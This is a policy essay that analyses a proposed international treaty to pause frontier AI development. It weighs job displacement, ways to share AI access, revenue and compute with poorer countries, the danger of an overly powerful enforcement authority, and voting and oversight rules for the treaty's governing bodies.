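A pause would give workers and governments more time to prepare for more capable AI. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Time to adapt is therefore worth most to workers in rich countries, while a long pause might do the most harm to poor countries that urgently need better services. Governments with too few doctors and teachers are unlikely to be enthusiastic about a pause if negotiators argue for it only as a way to protect jobs.

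A pause would not save all of those jobs, since employers could keep adopting existing models. It would mainly delay the next group of losses. Governments could use the delay to retrain workers, extend unemployment insurance and decide how to tax the owners of AI. If they did none of this during a one-year pause, displaced workers would be in the same position when it ended.

States without frontier developers would also have more time to secure a say in what happens next. They have more bargaining power before an agreement than after it, because the United States and China need them to refuse hidden data centres and smuggled chips. They would be wise to ask for specific benefits before they sign.

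### Sharing the benefits under a treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to attract them, with sanctions in reserve for those that refuse. The promise of access needs more detail, because governments tend to break promises to share when they need the goods at home. In 2020, governments and health organisations set up COVAX to supply Covid-19 vaccines fairly and aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply, and India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier when its own people began dying in large numbers. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

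Shared access means letting people in member countries use existing models cheaply or for free. If a billion people each used $1 worth of computing a month, it would cost $12 billion a year. A company could withdraw the service overnight, or its government could order it to, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. Publishing the weights is the safest guarantee of access because nobody can take them back, but for the same reason it would suit only weaker models that have passed safety tests. For stronger models, several countries could each host a copy under a contract that no single government could cancel, though every additional copy would give thieves another target.

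Nuclear fuel offers a precedent. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that meets the agency's conditions can buy from the reserve if it loses its normal supplier for political reasons. The reserve is credible because the agency owns the uranium and does not have to persuade a donor to give it up during a crisis.

Shared revenue would give members part of the money that AI companies earn. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company commits in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. If AI companies made $500 billion a year in profit and paid 10% of it into a fund, the resulting $50 billion would be about a quarter of what rich countries gave in development aid in 2024, but less than $8 for each person in the Global South. A pause would shrink the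 fund by postponing the most profitable systems. Companies are most willing to promise a share of profits that they don't yet have, but an early promise needs a binding contract and open accounts. Otherwise a company could move its profits to a subsidiary that had promised nothing.

If an agreement demands too much, the most important countries may stay out. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea required seabed mining companies to transfer technology on request and pay into an international fund. The United States refused to sign, partly because of those terms. A 1994 agreement removed the compulsory transfers, but the United States has still not joined.

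Shared compute would give poorer members access to AI chips. If the world now has close to 40 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 400,000, or about five times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Building that much capacity would cost about $20 billion at the per-unit cost of the largest data centre known in mid-2026. Local researchers could then adapt models and run them for local hospitals without renting compute from a foreign company.

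Sharing chips is the form of sharing most likely to conflict with the pause. A country with 400,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five weeks. If 50 countries had 8,000 each, no single site would be as dangerous, but inspectors would have 50 more places to watch. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer sites, partly so that governments could disable them if necessary. Keeping the shared chips in two or three neutral countries would make them easier to police, but the users would then depend on those countries' goodwill. A reasonable compromise might be regional centres that several states own together and that outsiders inspect continuously.

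All three kinds of sharing would be more credible if members received the benefits as a right and had something to withhold if they didn't. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might never receive. After four years of negotiation, WHO members agreed to a system in which vaccine makers sign supply contracts before a pandemic starts. No influenza pandemic has yet tested these contracts, but they exist because a poorer country had bargaining power and used it. Members of an AI treaty could similarly allow inspections to continue only if they received the promised chips or services. Carrying out that threat would weaken a safety measure, so members would have to make it rarely and settle disputes quickly.

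### The danger of a powerful enforcer

Critics such as Matthew Barnett, whose 2023 essay warned that a pause could last indefinitely, fear that enforcing one worldwide would require an authority strong enough to become tyrannical. As dangerous AI work requires fewer chips, inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and their users. The authority could use that power to find dissidents. Its rule might be permanent, because people could not flee beyond its reach and no rival state would be left to defeat it.

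How soon this danger arises depends on how fast methods improve. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If methods keep improving at the historical rate, with no research ban, then in a little under eight years a six-month training run on a cluster of that size could match Grok 4. A five-year agreement covering a few thousand data centres would therefore be far from a global police state, but an agreement lasting decades would look much more like one unless progress in methods almost stopped.

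Scher and colleagues recognise this, saying that if algorithms keep improving, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their research ban is partly meant to avoid such monitoring. But it would require monitoring a relatively small number of researchers instead, which is better for everyone else but not for them.

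The drafters also admit that a government could abuse their system of centralised chips, monitored training and tracked researchers, but they say the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control unrivalled economic, military and technological power, with hardly any public oversight. They say an agreement would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions.

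This reply is persuasive if one developer can turn a lead in AI into lasting control over everyone else. It is much weaker if several developers stay close together and their customers can switch between them, as they can today. MIRI itself seems less certain elsewhere. In a table comparing four possible futures, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of a harmful and lasting political order as "Mid" under a halt and also "Mid" if private companies carry on with light regulation. They give a "High" rating only to a national project in which the US government races for control. (The first of these two is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the author of the 2023 essay.)

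The two judgements are consistent if governments would eventually take over private development, and Barnett and Scher do expect governments to become more involved. The claim about concentrated power therefore depends on a prediction about what governments will do. On MIRI's own ratings, the main advantage of a halt is that it reduces the risk of losing control of AI from "High" to "Low". Someone who doubts that the risk is high has much less reason to accept a strong enforcer.

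Neither pausing AI development nor continuing it disperses every kind of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces economic, epistemic (influence over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical power among people, states, enterprises and AI systems, which it treats as a fourth actor in society. On this scheme, a pause gives states more authority over research and more physical control of chips, but leaves much of the companies' economic power intact. Without a pause, that economic power is likely to grow, and AI systems may make more decisions on their own.

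*The Digital Gorilla* recommends many centres of authority that check one another. Its proposals assume liberal democracies with market economies, which excludes China, one of the two governments that would run the draft treaty.

### Limits on the enforcers

The draft treaty restrains its governing bodies in several ways. The United States and China must both agree before its Executive Council takes any new action, and each can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can dismiss them earlier. In an urgent case, the head can change the limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

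These vetoes protect the two governments from each other, but they do not protect a third country, or American and Chinese citizens, from something both governments want. Other states may join the council's discussions by invitation, but only members decide. The council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues leave the choice to negotiators. They model the council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 members.

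The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol has a fairer system. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. When they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group. An AI council could similarly require majorities of both frontier and non-frontier states. Neither group could then overrule the other, and no single country could veto a decision.

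More vetoes make abuse harder but also slow the response to a breakout, so different decisions need different rules. A few members should be able to order an inspection of a suspected data centre. Extending the inspectors' powers, for example to search homes or read private messages, should require wide agreement, and those powers should expire unless members renew them. The limit on training could stay in force even if the most intrusive powers lapsed. Letting those powers lapse would help protect civil liberties, but inspectors would find fewer secret projects.

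It also helps to separate the people who detect violations from those who punish them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it has no police or army, and its members decide how to respond. It has operated since 1957 without coming close to governing any country. But uranium is much easier to tell apart from ordinary goods than computers are, so nuclear inspectors have never needed to read scientists' code or monitor their chatbot queries. An AI agency should need a warrant from an independent court to search a person's home, and researchers should be able to challenge the agency in court. These protections depend on courts that can overrule their own governments, which not every member country would have.

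Distributed governance starts with more separate authorities, but it leaves the power to build AI concentrated in companies that voters cannot remove. The last column of the table describes a combined approach, in which a treaty with an expiry date limits only the largest training runs, guarantees poorer members a share of chips and services, and leaves other AI rules to national authorities.

| | Pause by treaty | Distributed research and rule-making | Limited treaty with shared benefits |
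|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Existing models stay in use, but better ones come later. Non-members may lose access to chips. | Prices fall and local adaptation is easier. People without electricity or internet still gain little. | Poorer members have guaranteed access to existing models. They still wait for better ones. |
| Income | Current leaders keep their customers for a time. Workers get longer to adapt. | Users save money, while the owners of chips keep most of their income. | Poorer members receive chips or revenue, if the contracts hold. The sums are modest. |
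| Voice | Two governments decide under MIRI's draft, and others can only advise. | Many authorities can make rules, but few can influence how companies train frontier models. | Non-frontier states vote as a group and can block new powers. |
| Concentration of power | States gain control over chips and research. The danger grows the longer the pause lasts. | No single authority rules, but a few companies may gain decisive power if one pulls far ahead. | Companies and inspectors both face limits. The treaty is harder to negotiate and slower to respond. |
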